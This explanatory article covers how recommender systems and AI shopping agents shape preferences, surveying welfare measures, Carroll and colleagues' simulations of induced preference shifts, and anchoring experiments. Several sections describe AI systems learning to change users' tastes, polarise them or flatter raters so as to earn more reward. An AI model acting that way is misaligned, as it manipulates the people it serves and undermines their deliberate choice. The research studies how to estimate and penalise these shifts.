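# How algorithmic recommendation and delegated choice shape human preferences and welfare

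## Recommenders, AI agents and what it means to prefer something

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommenders pick the next song on a streaming service, the posts at the top of a social media feed and the products on a shop's front page. AI agents, which are newer, use large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI models behind today's chatbots, to take actions for a person, such as buying or bargaining. Both kinds of software come between people and their options, so researchers want to know whether they change what people want, whether software can identify what a person wants, and whether people end up better off when it chooses for them. The answers depend on what it means to prefer something, which economists and philosophers were debating long before recommender systems existed.

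### How a recommender works

Large recommenders generally work in four steps. The first is to gather candidates. A video service may hold millions of items, far too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so a fast and rough procedure pulls out perhaps a few hundred: videos from channels the user follows, videos resembling ones the user finished, videos that people with similar histories watched. Next, a slower and more exact model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, for instance the probability of a click, a like, a reply or a full viewing. The system then ranks the candidates by a score that combines these predictions. In a simple form, the score of item *i* for user *u* is a weighted sum:

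score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that response. In the last step, the system records what the user did and learns from it, so each response affects later predictions.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45 and ranks higher, although the user is much less likely to like it. Most of the responses that a company can easily weigh are forms of engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. The company has no record of whether users are glad an hour later that they spent the evening this way, unless someone asks them.

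Learning from responses also creates a feedback loop, which computer scientists have modelled formally by letting users' tastes change. The log covers only the items the system showed, and what it showed earlier may have influenced the responses. If a user comes to like comic clips after a month of seeing them, the system's predictions for those clips go up, and no one can tell from the log whether the feed discovered the taste or created it.

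### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system make a choice that the person would otherwise make. A ranked list delegates the least, because the user still picks, though mostly from the items near the top. A chatbot user describes a need, gets back one or a few options with reasons, and then decides. An agent can both decide and act, and the person it acts for, the principal, may see only the receipt. Some products fall in between. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) describes Meta's Muse, which can search for products and prepare purchases for the user to approve, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets eligible users pay through an AI agent.

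People may delegate to get a better decision. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that they may also accept a decision of similar or even lower quality because delegating takes much less effort. A test that scores only the quality of the purchase would miss that second motive. The paper also notes that some tasks are easier to delegate than others. An agent selling a house has to account for how the owner trades off price against speed, while an agent buying one has to weigh commute, schools, size, neighbourhood and dozens of other things.

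Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, use the term "proxy consumer" for an AI that recommends or buys on a person's behalf. People can't specify in advance what they would want in every case, so the proxy's choices will differ somewhat from their preferences, and the resulting purchases will look as if the person had made mistakes. Delegation also changes what an observer can learn about preferences from choices. A click on a ranked list is at least the user's own choice, whereas an agent's purchase reveals the person's preferences only to the extent that the agent got them right.

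Estimates of how widely people shop with AI depend on the measure. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this growth rate doesn't show what share of all shopping involves AI. Surveys of shoppers' plans also differ. In a Bank of America survey that Sataua reports, 72% of Americans said they did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% a year before; 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals and 14% for gift ideas. YouGov found that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026) reports that 65% of shoppers would accept an AI's gift suggestions, but only 23% would let it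 pay.

### What a choice reveals

AI traffic can rise even as more people say they will not use AI. Adobe counted visits, while Bank of America asked about plans and has no data on whether shoppers are using AI less. Economists call the first kind of evidence revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from the person's choices. Stated preference is what the person says when asked. People can state a preference without having to act on it, and they cannot always put their wants into words. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of ranking the whole Netflix catalogue, which is impractical even for someone who could in principle do it. Economists have usually trusted choices more because they have consequences for the person choosing, but choices are also imperfect evidence.

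Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, identifies a conceptual problem with preferences. If "preference" is only another name for a choice, it cannot explain the choice. If it means something behind the choice, then someone has to say which of a person's whims, aspirations, judgements and drives it refers to, and how to detect it. Sunstein also argues that sometimes no preference exists independently of context. For example, people often value a thing more when the law has assigned it to them than when it has assigned it to someone else. This is a problem for a government that wants to take preferences as it finds them, because its own earlier decisions helped to shape them.

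*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) represents a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, including what the person knows about them. *d* is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect behaviour but should not count in judging the outcome, such as the order of the options, the default, an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand, or the time of choosing. Much of what a recommender controls belongs under *d*. A person may choose differently under (*X*, *d*₁) and (*X*, *d*₂) without having changed in any other way. Changing *X* can also have odd effects. In the paper's example, based loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is on offer, but takes nothing when faced with thirty flavours. These choices do not settle whether the shopper "really" prefers jam to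 no jam.

An observed choice reflects taste, the options and how they are presented, and error, such as a misread price or a slip of the thumb. People's choices can therefore change without their tastes changing. In the standard economic view of a carbon tax, as Lucas (2024) describes it, the tax makes petrol more expensive and people drive less, but they want to drive as much as before and would do so again if the tax were removed. Lucas argues that such taxes can also shape preferences. A useful test of whether an influence has changed people's tastes is to remove it and see whether they return to their earlier choices.

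A person who watched few cooking videos in January may watch many in June for several reasons. The feed may offer more of them, which is a change in exposure. The person may have learned that one channel's recipes work, which is a change in belief but not in underlying wants. They may open the same channel every evening without considering anything else, which is habit. Or their taste may have changed, which is a preference shift. In that case, they would still pick cooking over the sport they used to pick if given the January options, the same information and a pause long enough to break the routine. Restoring the January options removes an effect of exposure at once, while a habit may take weeks to fade. An experiment that only counts viewing while the new feed is running cannot distinguish between these explanations, and inferring tastes from choices is hard even with better data.

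### Measures of welfare

Studies of recommenders and agents use several stand-ins for welfare, or how well off a person is. One is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to have something. It forces people to make a trade-off, but it also depends on things that should not matter. Ownership raises it, as Sunstein argues, and so can seeing an irrelevant number, which Bernheim and Rangel class as an anchor. Another is stated satisfaction, such as a rating of a song or purchase. It is easy to collect, but people rate against what they expected or knew about, so a mediocre pick from a poor list can get a high rating.

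Regret, the wish to have chosen otherwise, can reveal mistakes that a rating taken at the time would miss, but only if the person finds out about the alternative. A traveller who never learns of a cheaper flight won't regret missing it. Life satisfaction covers a person's whole life, so a single feed or purchase will barely change it. People also adjust to their circumstances, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* raises the concern that they may report more well-being than their objective situation warrants. Money gained is the most exact of the five measures but also the narrowest, because it leaves out the time, the worry and whatever the person wanted the money for. Bernheim argues in a later paper on the subject that both inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly "encounter serious conceptual difficulties".

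### When the system has changed the tastes

All of these measures except money depend on the person's tastes, which the system being judged may have changed. For example, a viewer might rate an evening of documentaries 8 out of 10 in January and an evening of short clips 5. After a year on a feed full of clips, the same viewer rates documentaries 4 and clips 7, and watches clips. Watching clips instead of documentaries leaves the viewer three points an evening worse off by the January ratings and three points better off by the December ratings. Comparing the 8 from January with the 7 from December assumes that both ratings use the same scale, which the viewer can no longer confirm because their tastes have changed.

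Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, raises this problem in another setting. He asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may have shaped the wants. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox does not want them, but it thinks them sour only because they are out of reach. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is possible. A feed can raise the same problem in the opposite direction, by building up a want for whatever it has plenty of.

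One answer is to judge by the earlier tastes, which the system did not influence. This prevents a feed from being judged a success merely because it changed users' tastes to match what it shows. But it also treats every acquired taste as a harm. A listener who came to love opera because a recommender kept suggesting it would count as worse off for each evening spent at the opera. The earlier tastes also had outside influences. If Sunstein is right that preferences depend on the rules and allocations already in place, then radio schedules, shop shelves and last year's feed helped shape the January tastes, and the only reason to give those tastes priority is that they came first.

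Judging a recommender by its users' later tastes respects the people who have to live with the result. The problem, as Elster argues in *Sour Grapes*, is that if preferences adapt without limit, any action will satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy preferences gives no reason to choose one action over another. By this standard, a recommender that could make its users love anything would score perfectly whatever it showed them.

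To avoid picking sides, Bernheim and Rangel call option *x* better than option *y*, written *x P\* y*, only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any ancillary condition that counts. They prove that this relation never forms a cycle, even when the underlying choices are badly inconsistent, and that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice. The time of choosing is an ancillary condition, so the rule applies to the viewer above. Clips would be better than documentaries only if the viewer never chose documentaries over clips in January or in December. The viewer has chosen each over the other, so this cautious rule ranks neither higher, and the same is true in the other cases that people argue about.

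The rule allows an analyst to discard some choices first, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. If the analyst discards the December choices on that ground, only the January choices count. But as Bernheim and Rangel say of a person who chooses one way in advance and another way in the moment, the pattern of choices alone cannot establish which ones to discard. The analyst also needs an account of manipulation. Sunstein gave one in an interview for Mineo's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'* (2026), where he defined manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He likes recommendation algorithms but objects to them when they exploit missing information or known biases.

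This leads to a test of reflective endorsement, which is whether the person would want to keep the taste after learning how it came about. The opera lover probably would. The test also fits a contrast in Elster's book between the fox, whose desires change through a mechanism he is unaware of, and a Buddhist who sets out to want less. But the test is hard to apply, because hardly anyone examines an evening's viewing in this way, and researchers have to guess at the answer or prompt it with a survey. An influence that lasts long enough could also shape the standards people use to judge their own tastes.

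The remaining answer is to use a standard that does not depend on taste, such as health, knowledge, savings or what a person is able to do. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* applies this approach to financial services. Under its standard, an AI system should give accurate information, treat similar customers alike, leave them in control and offer a remedy when something goes wrong. A bank cannot meet these obligations by making its customers like bad service. However, someone has to decide what the standard includes, and users may reasonably reject those choices. The approach also suits some decisions much better than others. An auditor can check whether an investment agent lost its user's savings, but has no comparable way to show that someone should have listened to a different song.

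## A simulated recommender that changes its users' tastes

People may come to like whatever a feed keeps showing them, so a recommender can change tastes by accident. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the stronger claim that a system rewarded for clicks gains by changing its users. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the passage from his book *Human Compatible*. Russell thinks that, to collect clicks, it is better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like to click on. Once users are more predictable, the system can feed them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

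A recommender could learn to change its users' tastes without having any intentions. Training reinforces whatever patterns of recommendation brought in more clicks, and some of those patterns may have worked by changing users' tastes. This can happen only if the items shown affect later tastes, some tastes produce more clicks than others, and training counts clicks far enough ahead for the later gain to outweigh the early loss.

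An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a system fills one slot per round with either topic A or topic B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.5, however often it appears. The probability for B starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time the system shows it, up to 0.9. Over 5 rounds, showing only A earns 2.5 clicks on average, and showing only B earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.0. Over 20 rounds, A earns 10. B earns 4.4 in the first eight rounds and 0.9 in each of the remaining twelve, for a total of 15.2. The totals for A and B are equal after round 7. A system trained to maximise clicks over 5 rounds will therefore show A, and one trained over 20 rounds will show B.

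Twenty rounds of B are worth 20 × 0.2 = 4 clicks by the user's original tastes and 18 by their final tastes, while A is worth 10 by both. The company sees 15.2 clicks and has no reason to think that anything went wrong.

### The simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turned the argument into a working simulation. Russell is one of the authors. They represent a user's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers, the vector *u*ₜ, and each item as a vector *x* of the same length. The value of an item to the user is the product of the two:

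value = *x* · *u*ₜ = *x*₁*u*₁ + *x*₂*u*₂ + …

Suppose a user's tastes are (0.8, 0.2), where the first number stands for comedy and the second for sport. A pure comedy clip, (1, 0), is worth 0.8 to this user, and a pure sport clip, (0, 1), is worth 0.2. A clip that is half comedy and half sport, (0.5, 0.5), is worth 0.5.

At each step the recommender offers a slate (a list of items) and the user picks one. The recommender's policy is its rule for choosing the next slate from the history of slates and picks. Users tend to pick items they value, but not always the one they value most. The probability of picking *x* is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by *e* raised to the power β*x* · *u*ₜ, where β sets how closely picks follow tastes. If comedy and sport are equally common on the slate, the user above picks comedy 65% of the time when β is 1 and 92% of the time when β is 4.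 The average value of a pick rises from 0.59 to 0.75, even though the user's tastes, *u*ₜ, stay the same. In the simulation β depends on the user's tastes, so users with certain tastes are more predictable, and predictable users produce more engagement.

After each slate, users' tastes shift according to a rule the authors adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and others. Users expect future slates to look like the present one, but with its most common items even more common, and they drift towards tastes that would suit the items they expect. When judging a possible new set of tastes, they give a weight of 0.9 to how well the expected items suit their present tastes and 0.1 to how well those items would suit the new ones.

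For simplicity, the simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle. Users' tastes start near 130°. Users are most predictable when their tastes are at 270°, with a smaller peak in predictability at 80°.

### Forecasting a shift before deployment

A platform's logs record the slates users saw and the items they picked, but not their tastes. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on logs collected under earlier recommenders. The network uses a user's history to estimate the probability of each possible *u*ₜ at the next step. The choice formula converts that estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the actual picks.

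The trained network can then forecast how a new recommender would change users' tastes before anyone uses it. The network estimates the user's current tastes, the new recommender offers a slate, and the computer draws a simulated pick. The slate and pick are added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives the forecast.

The method was tested on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and the rest for checking. The estimates were about as good as those of a benchmark that was given the exact rules by which the users' tastes change. The network also forecast the drift under a purely random recommender, which had not produced any of the training data. This was a fairly easy test, since half the data came from a recommender that behaved like the random one 80% of the time.

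### Safe shifts and the distance formula

Predicting how tastes will change doesn't establish whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag any policy that takes users far from them, which avoids having to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change, so that users keep their initial tastes, *u*₀. The other is "natural" change, ideally the way tastes would develop in someone able to see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they substitute the tastes a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random.

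The distance between the shift under a policy π and a safe shift is

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(π) − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks under π, and E is the expected value. The formula measures how much more the user values these picks with the tastes the policy produced than with the safe tastes. In the two-topic example, 20 rounds of B give a distance of 15.2 − 4 = 11.2 from the user's initial tastes, while 20 rounds of A give a distance of zero.

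A penalised recommender maximises engagement minus these distances. After rescaling, this is the same as scoring each pick by current tastes, first tastes and natural tastes, then adding the three scores. If only current and first tastes count, and count equally, B scores 15.2 + 4 = 19.2 over 20 rounds and A scores 10 + 10 = 20, so the recommender chooses A. B overtakes A after round 28, so over longer horizons the penalty no longer prevents the recommender from choosing B.

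### Results

The authors compared short-sighted policies, which count only the next pick, with long-horizon policies. They trained both types, each with and without the penalty, by reinforcement learning, which finds by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The table gives the value of the users' picks as judged by each set of tastes. Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

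| Picks valued by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| First tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon policy shifted users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. It produced the most engagement as measured by users' current tastes, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. Its total score was 35% below the short-sighted policy's, which was 40% below the penalised long-horizon policy's.

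The second percentage shows that the training worked, since the total is what the penalised policy was trained to maximise. It does not show that users were better off by some independent standard. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% less than 7.49, a drop that would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

### Why short-sighted systems also shift tastes

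The short-sighted policy moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. Its training does not reward it for changing users so that they click more later, but every slate it offers still affects them. Suppose topic B had started at 0.6 instead of 0.2. A short-sighted system would show B because 0.6 is higher than A's 0.5, and three rounds later the probability would be 0.9. A mild preference would have become a strong one without the system ever showing A.

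Some kinds of influence even earn a system more reward over a short horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which wins a click today but reduces trust in the platform later. A system that counts only today's click ignores that loss. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platforms that had to choose between engagement and retention, meaning users who keep coming back, would choose retention. This gives platforms a commercial reason to use longer horizons, which should reduce clickbait but also brings them closer to the conditions for Russell's argument.

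### Limits of the simulation

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing users' tastes, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. Their result shows that Russell's mechanism can work in software. A study of simulated users cannot establish how often, or how far, real users' tastes can be moved in this way.

The method also assumes that the choice formula is known. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because different tastes can produce the same picks. The network's estimates stayed fairly accurate with a moderately wrong formula but got worse with a more seriously wrong one. Wrong formulas also predicted picks less accurately, which gives a designer some warning.

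Another weakness appears when the network is also used to estimate the scores. One long-horizon policy, trained on the network's simulated picks without the penalty, had a true total of 3.36, while the network's estimate was 7.17. This was the most harmful policy, and the estimates still ranked it well below the penalised one. But they made it look twice as good as it was, and a designer deciding whether to launch it would have only the estimate.

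The random recommender is a questionable stand-in for natural change, because a random feed also shapes tastes. Tastes formed without any recommender have outside influences too. In the two-topic example, a feed that alternates A and B would also raise B to 0.9, by round 15. Judged by the tastes this feed produces, 20 rounds of B are worth 12.4. That is only 2.8 less than their value judged by the tastes that showing B produces, while their value judged by the initial tastes is 11.2 less. If all three valuations count equally, B now beats A by 31.6 to 30, and the penalised recommender goes back to pushing B.

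### Whether deployed systems do this

zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' tastes but doubts that systems were doing so in 2021. Making people more predictable is hard, and the gain would probably be small compared with random noise and with the clicks available from showing people what they already like. A commenter in the same thread, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation for extreme feeds: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result, but the system would have shown the same items if they had not.

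Both explanations predict the same feed, so observing a feed can't show which is right. reallyeli suggests giving a system a choice between an item that is likely to get a click and a less clickable item that polarises the people who do click. A system that optimised only for immediate clicks would choose the first. zdgroff suggests giving one group a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group has become more predictable. This resembles the test of removing an influence to see what remains, but, as zdgroff notes, the first group may simply have learned more.

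The necessary techniques exist in industry. Another commenter points to a paper on Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, though it is unclear whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well. Academic work on changing users' political views has relied on simulations. In one by Evans and Kasirzadeh, a simple system learned to polarise simulated users who were programmed to become more polarised when they saw opposing views. Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), built on that work by rewarding systems for moving political beliefs in a chosen direction. Sparr states that the thesis does not prove such manipulation is happening or is even possible with current methods.

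Evidence from real platforms is thinner and more mixed. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites audits that did not find the strong polarisation that theoretical models imply. But in a Spotify field experiment, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), personalised recommendations affected what listeners sought out on their own. An experiment on X, covered later, looked for political effects that persist after the algorithm is turned off. There are good mathematical grounds for the incentive Russell describes, but no one has shown that a deployed system changes tastes because doing so increases later clicks.

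A recommender may change users' tastes because the change increases its future reward, or as a side effect of showing people what they click on today. The difference may not matter much to users, since their tastes could change just as far either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. In the first case, designers can penalise the change or shorten the system's planning horizon. Shortening the horizon won't help in the second.

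### Reward functions that an AI can influence

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended the problem from recommenders to AI systems in general. Designers usually train a system to maximise a reward function, which scores outcomes according to what people want, and they treat that function as fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same event may score well or badly depending on which θ is used to score it.

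In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If every step counts as Bob rates it at the time, two steps add up to zero and three to +100, so any system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. A theorem extends this result to cases with two possible states of mind and no way back from the second. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. The two-topic example has more states but depends on the same comparison, with 0.9 clicks a round after the change against 0.5 without it.

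The obvious response is to score by better-chosen tastes. The authors compare eight ways of doing this and find a problem with each.

| Tastes that score the outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changes that pay off later |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before the change |
| Those the person has at the start | Can lock the person in |
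| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on any improvement over that path |
| Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter their course | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait and weakens the system |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set |
| Every set the person could come to have; each must rate the AI at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

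According to the paper, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first row. Chatbots trained on human ratings are closer to the second, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have won them over. Scoring by first tastes can go badly wrong, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that serves his first tastes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new tastes.

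The last row is as cautious as Bernheim and Rangel's rule and has a similar drawback. Bob's two states of mind disagree, so only inaction passes. Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender, since something has to appear on the front page. Nor can we tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe an influence that seems welcome, as when a listener comes to love opera. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) challenge the usual justification for recommenders, that they benefit people by satisfying their preferences.

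### Users based on psychology

Whether changing users' tastes benefits a recommender depends on how tastes change. Curmei and colleagues object that the 2022 simulation uses a borrowed rule for this, with no discussion of whether it applies to people using recommenders. They propose starting from effects that psychologists have observed in experiments, and they model three of them. In each model, *v*ₜ is the recommended item and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change.

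Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, so tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item:

*u*ₜ₊₁ − *u*ₜ = γ(*v*ₜ − *u*ₜ)

With γ at 0.1, showing the same item seven times closes about half the gap. In one cited experiment, each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of a product's shape by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points.

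Under operant conditioning, people move towards items that turn out better than expected and away from those that turn out worse. In the simulations, a recommender that always showed the top-scoring item produced cycles. The user's liking rose and their expectations caught up. A small disappointment then set off a decline, and the user lost interest until something else surprised them. The authors know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and treat them as a prediction to check, or possibly the result of a flaw in their formula.

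Under hedonic adaptation, people return to a baseline *u*\* whatever the feed shows:

*u*ₜ₊₁ − *u*ₜ = γ(*u*\* − *u*ₜ)

These three rules affect Russell's argument differently. Mere exposure supports it, since a system can move tastes towards whatever it repeats. If tastes followed hedonic adaptation alone, a recommender could not change them. Several effects probably shape real users' tastes together, and Curmei and colleagues have not fitted their equations to data from a working recommender. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) raises the possibility that people often discover what they like only by trying it. If so, some apparent changes in taste may be users learning what they already liked.

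### Accurate recommendations and boredom

In the 2022 simulation, the danger is that a system changes people too much. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a 2026 model with almost the opposite danger, that listeners never acquire tastes they would have enjoyed. Knight assumes that enjoyment of a style follows an inverted U, rising with the first exposures and falling as the style grows stale. Low engagement may therefore mean that something is bad or only that it is still unfamiliar.

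Knight studies two kinds of curator, either of which could be software or a person. One understands the curve but judges results over weeks or months, while tastes take years to form, so it drops unfamiliar music before listeners have had time to come to like it. The other treats engagement as a fixed sign of quality and overlooks the effect of its own past recommendations. It reaches what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps recommending the same things, and it never tries anything that would prove them wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes one form of this called straddling. The curator plays a good item until listeners tire of it, plays a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor, and never learns that listeners would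 enjoy the good one again after a break.

In Knight's simulations, averaged over 1,000 trials, moderate prediction errors increased listeners' long-run enjoyment, because the mistakes gave them a break from overplayed favourites and a chance to come to like unfamiliar styles. With too much error, enjoyment fell again. Knight illustrates the idea with hip-hop, which took about two decades to become the top-selling music in the United States. Knight suggests that an engagement-driven algorithm might have dropped it after poor early tests.

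Knight's remedies are hard to reconcile with those of Carroll and colleagues. Keeping listeners close to their first tastes, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, would have kept disco fans on disco. Knight wants platforms to judge results over longer periods, but in the two-topic example, a long horizon rewards the system for changing tastes. The two positions are compatible only if platforms measure something better than clicks over the longer period. A system optimized for enjoyment over ten years might introduce people to hip-hop, but if it were optimized for clicks, it might steer them toward whatever makes them most predictable.

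Knight's model is also untested on real listeners. Salvador (2026) explains in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model uses no subscriber data from any platform, and that a service could add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. Salvador reports that Spotify did something like this with a new podcast recommender, which raised discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in the company's own tests. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, agree that short-sightedly repeating past successes quickly bores users, and they work on systems that learn how much repetition a user will accept.

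*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports the largest experiment on the question, a test with 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles and increased overall engagement. This counts against the idea that more accurate recommendations must narrow what people watch. But each viewer could still have been getting more of one familiar style even as total viewing spread across more titles, and Knight distrusts engagement as a measure. A direct test would compare algorithmic playlists with ones chosen by human editors and follow listeners long enough to see who gets bored first. Knight predicts that listeners with the algorithmic playlists would.

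## Songs, films and television: what a recommendation does to taste and enjoyment

Simulated users have whatever tastes their programmers give them, so evidence that recommenders change real tastes has to come from people. Songs, films and television suit this research because people often rate them and can easily try something new. Some of the earlier experiments tested a very small influence, a predicted rating shown on a screen.

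### Predicted ratings as anchors

Recommenders often show users a prediction of how much they will like something, such as 4 stars out of 5. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether these predictions affect the ratings people give after watching. The journal version is *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

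In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Beforehand, some read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and others read 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People shown the 1.5-star prediction gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, those shown 4.5 gave it 3.48, and those shown no prediction gave it 3.22. This is an example of what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's judgements end up close to a number they have just seen.

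Other participants saw the number only after the episode, just before rating it. The gap in ratings between high and low predictions was then 0.55 stars instead of 0.70, not a significant difference. A number that appears after the episode can't have changed how much people enjoyed watching it. The wording of the prediction mattered more than its timing. When participants read that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant. They seem to have treated the prediction as evidence and discounted it when the system seemed unreliable.

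The second experiment used a working recommender, trained on ratings from the first. For each of 197 people, it chose a programme they had not seen, and the researchers showed them its true prediction of their rating, a prediction 1.5 stars too high or too low, or no prediction. People rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction on average when shown the inflated one, and 0.12 below it when shown the deflated one. Showing the true prediction made almost no difference on average, since ratings were 0.13 stars above it when people saw it and 0.14 above it when they saw no prediction.

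In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted many of the displayed predictions by between half a star and 1.5 stars. Ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star of shift. The team's later review gives this as the general figure, but the television experiments imply a smaller effect. When predictions differed by three stars, ratings differed by 0.70 stars in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, or 0.23 and 0.17 per star. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift and a person's ratings varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87.

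Anchors also affect what people will pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), participants named their own prices, up to 99 cents, for digital songs shown with predicted ratings. They offered more when the predictions were higher, even when they had to listen to a sample first. They can't simply have copied the number, since the predictions were in stars and the prices in cents. The team's review puts the effect at almost 20% per star, while their article reposted by Low (2018) gives 12% to 17%. At 15%, a buyer who would have offered 50 cents for a song loses about 8 cents by offering 58 for the same song after a one-star exaggeration.

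The researchers have sometimes drawn broader conclusions. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, they write that recommendations "actually shape" preferences. The Carlson School of Management, where some of them work, suggests that people are building playlists of music they might not have liked if they had heard it offline. But the experiments measured ratings and prices within a single session. To show that tastes had changed, the researchers would have had to find that people shown an inflated prediction still chose the sitcom or song weeks later, when no predicted rating was displayed.

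### Anchored ratings in the training data

A distorted rating can matter even if the user's taste stays the same, because the recommender learns from that rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues explain in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) that designers treat ratings as the truth about what users like, and assume that the system's own predictions did not influence those ratings.

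Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and the system predicts 4. If the prediction pulls the rating up by 0.35 stars for each star of difference, the user reports 3.35. The system's error appears to be 0.65 stars when it is really 1, so the company thinks its predictions are better than they are. The system also learns from a rating that is too high. If it predicts 3.35 for the next similar film, the user reports 3.12, and then 3.04 the time after that. The error fades as long as nothing else keeps the prediction high. But a seller who profits from good ratings might find a way to hold the prediction at 4, and the user's ratings would then stay at 3.35 and appear to support that prediction.

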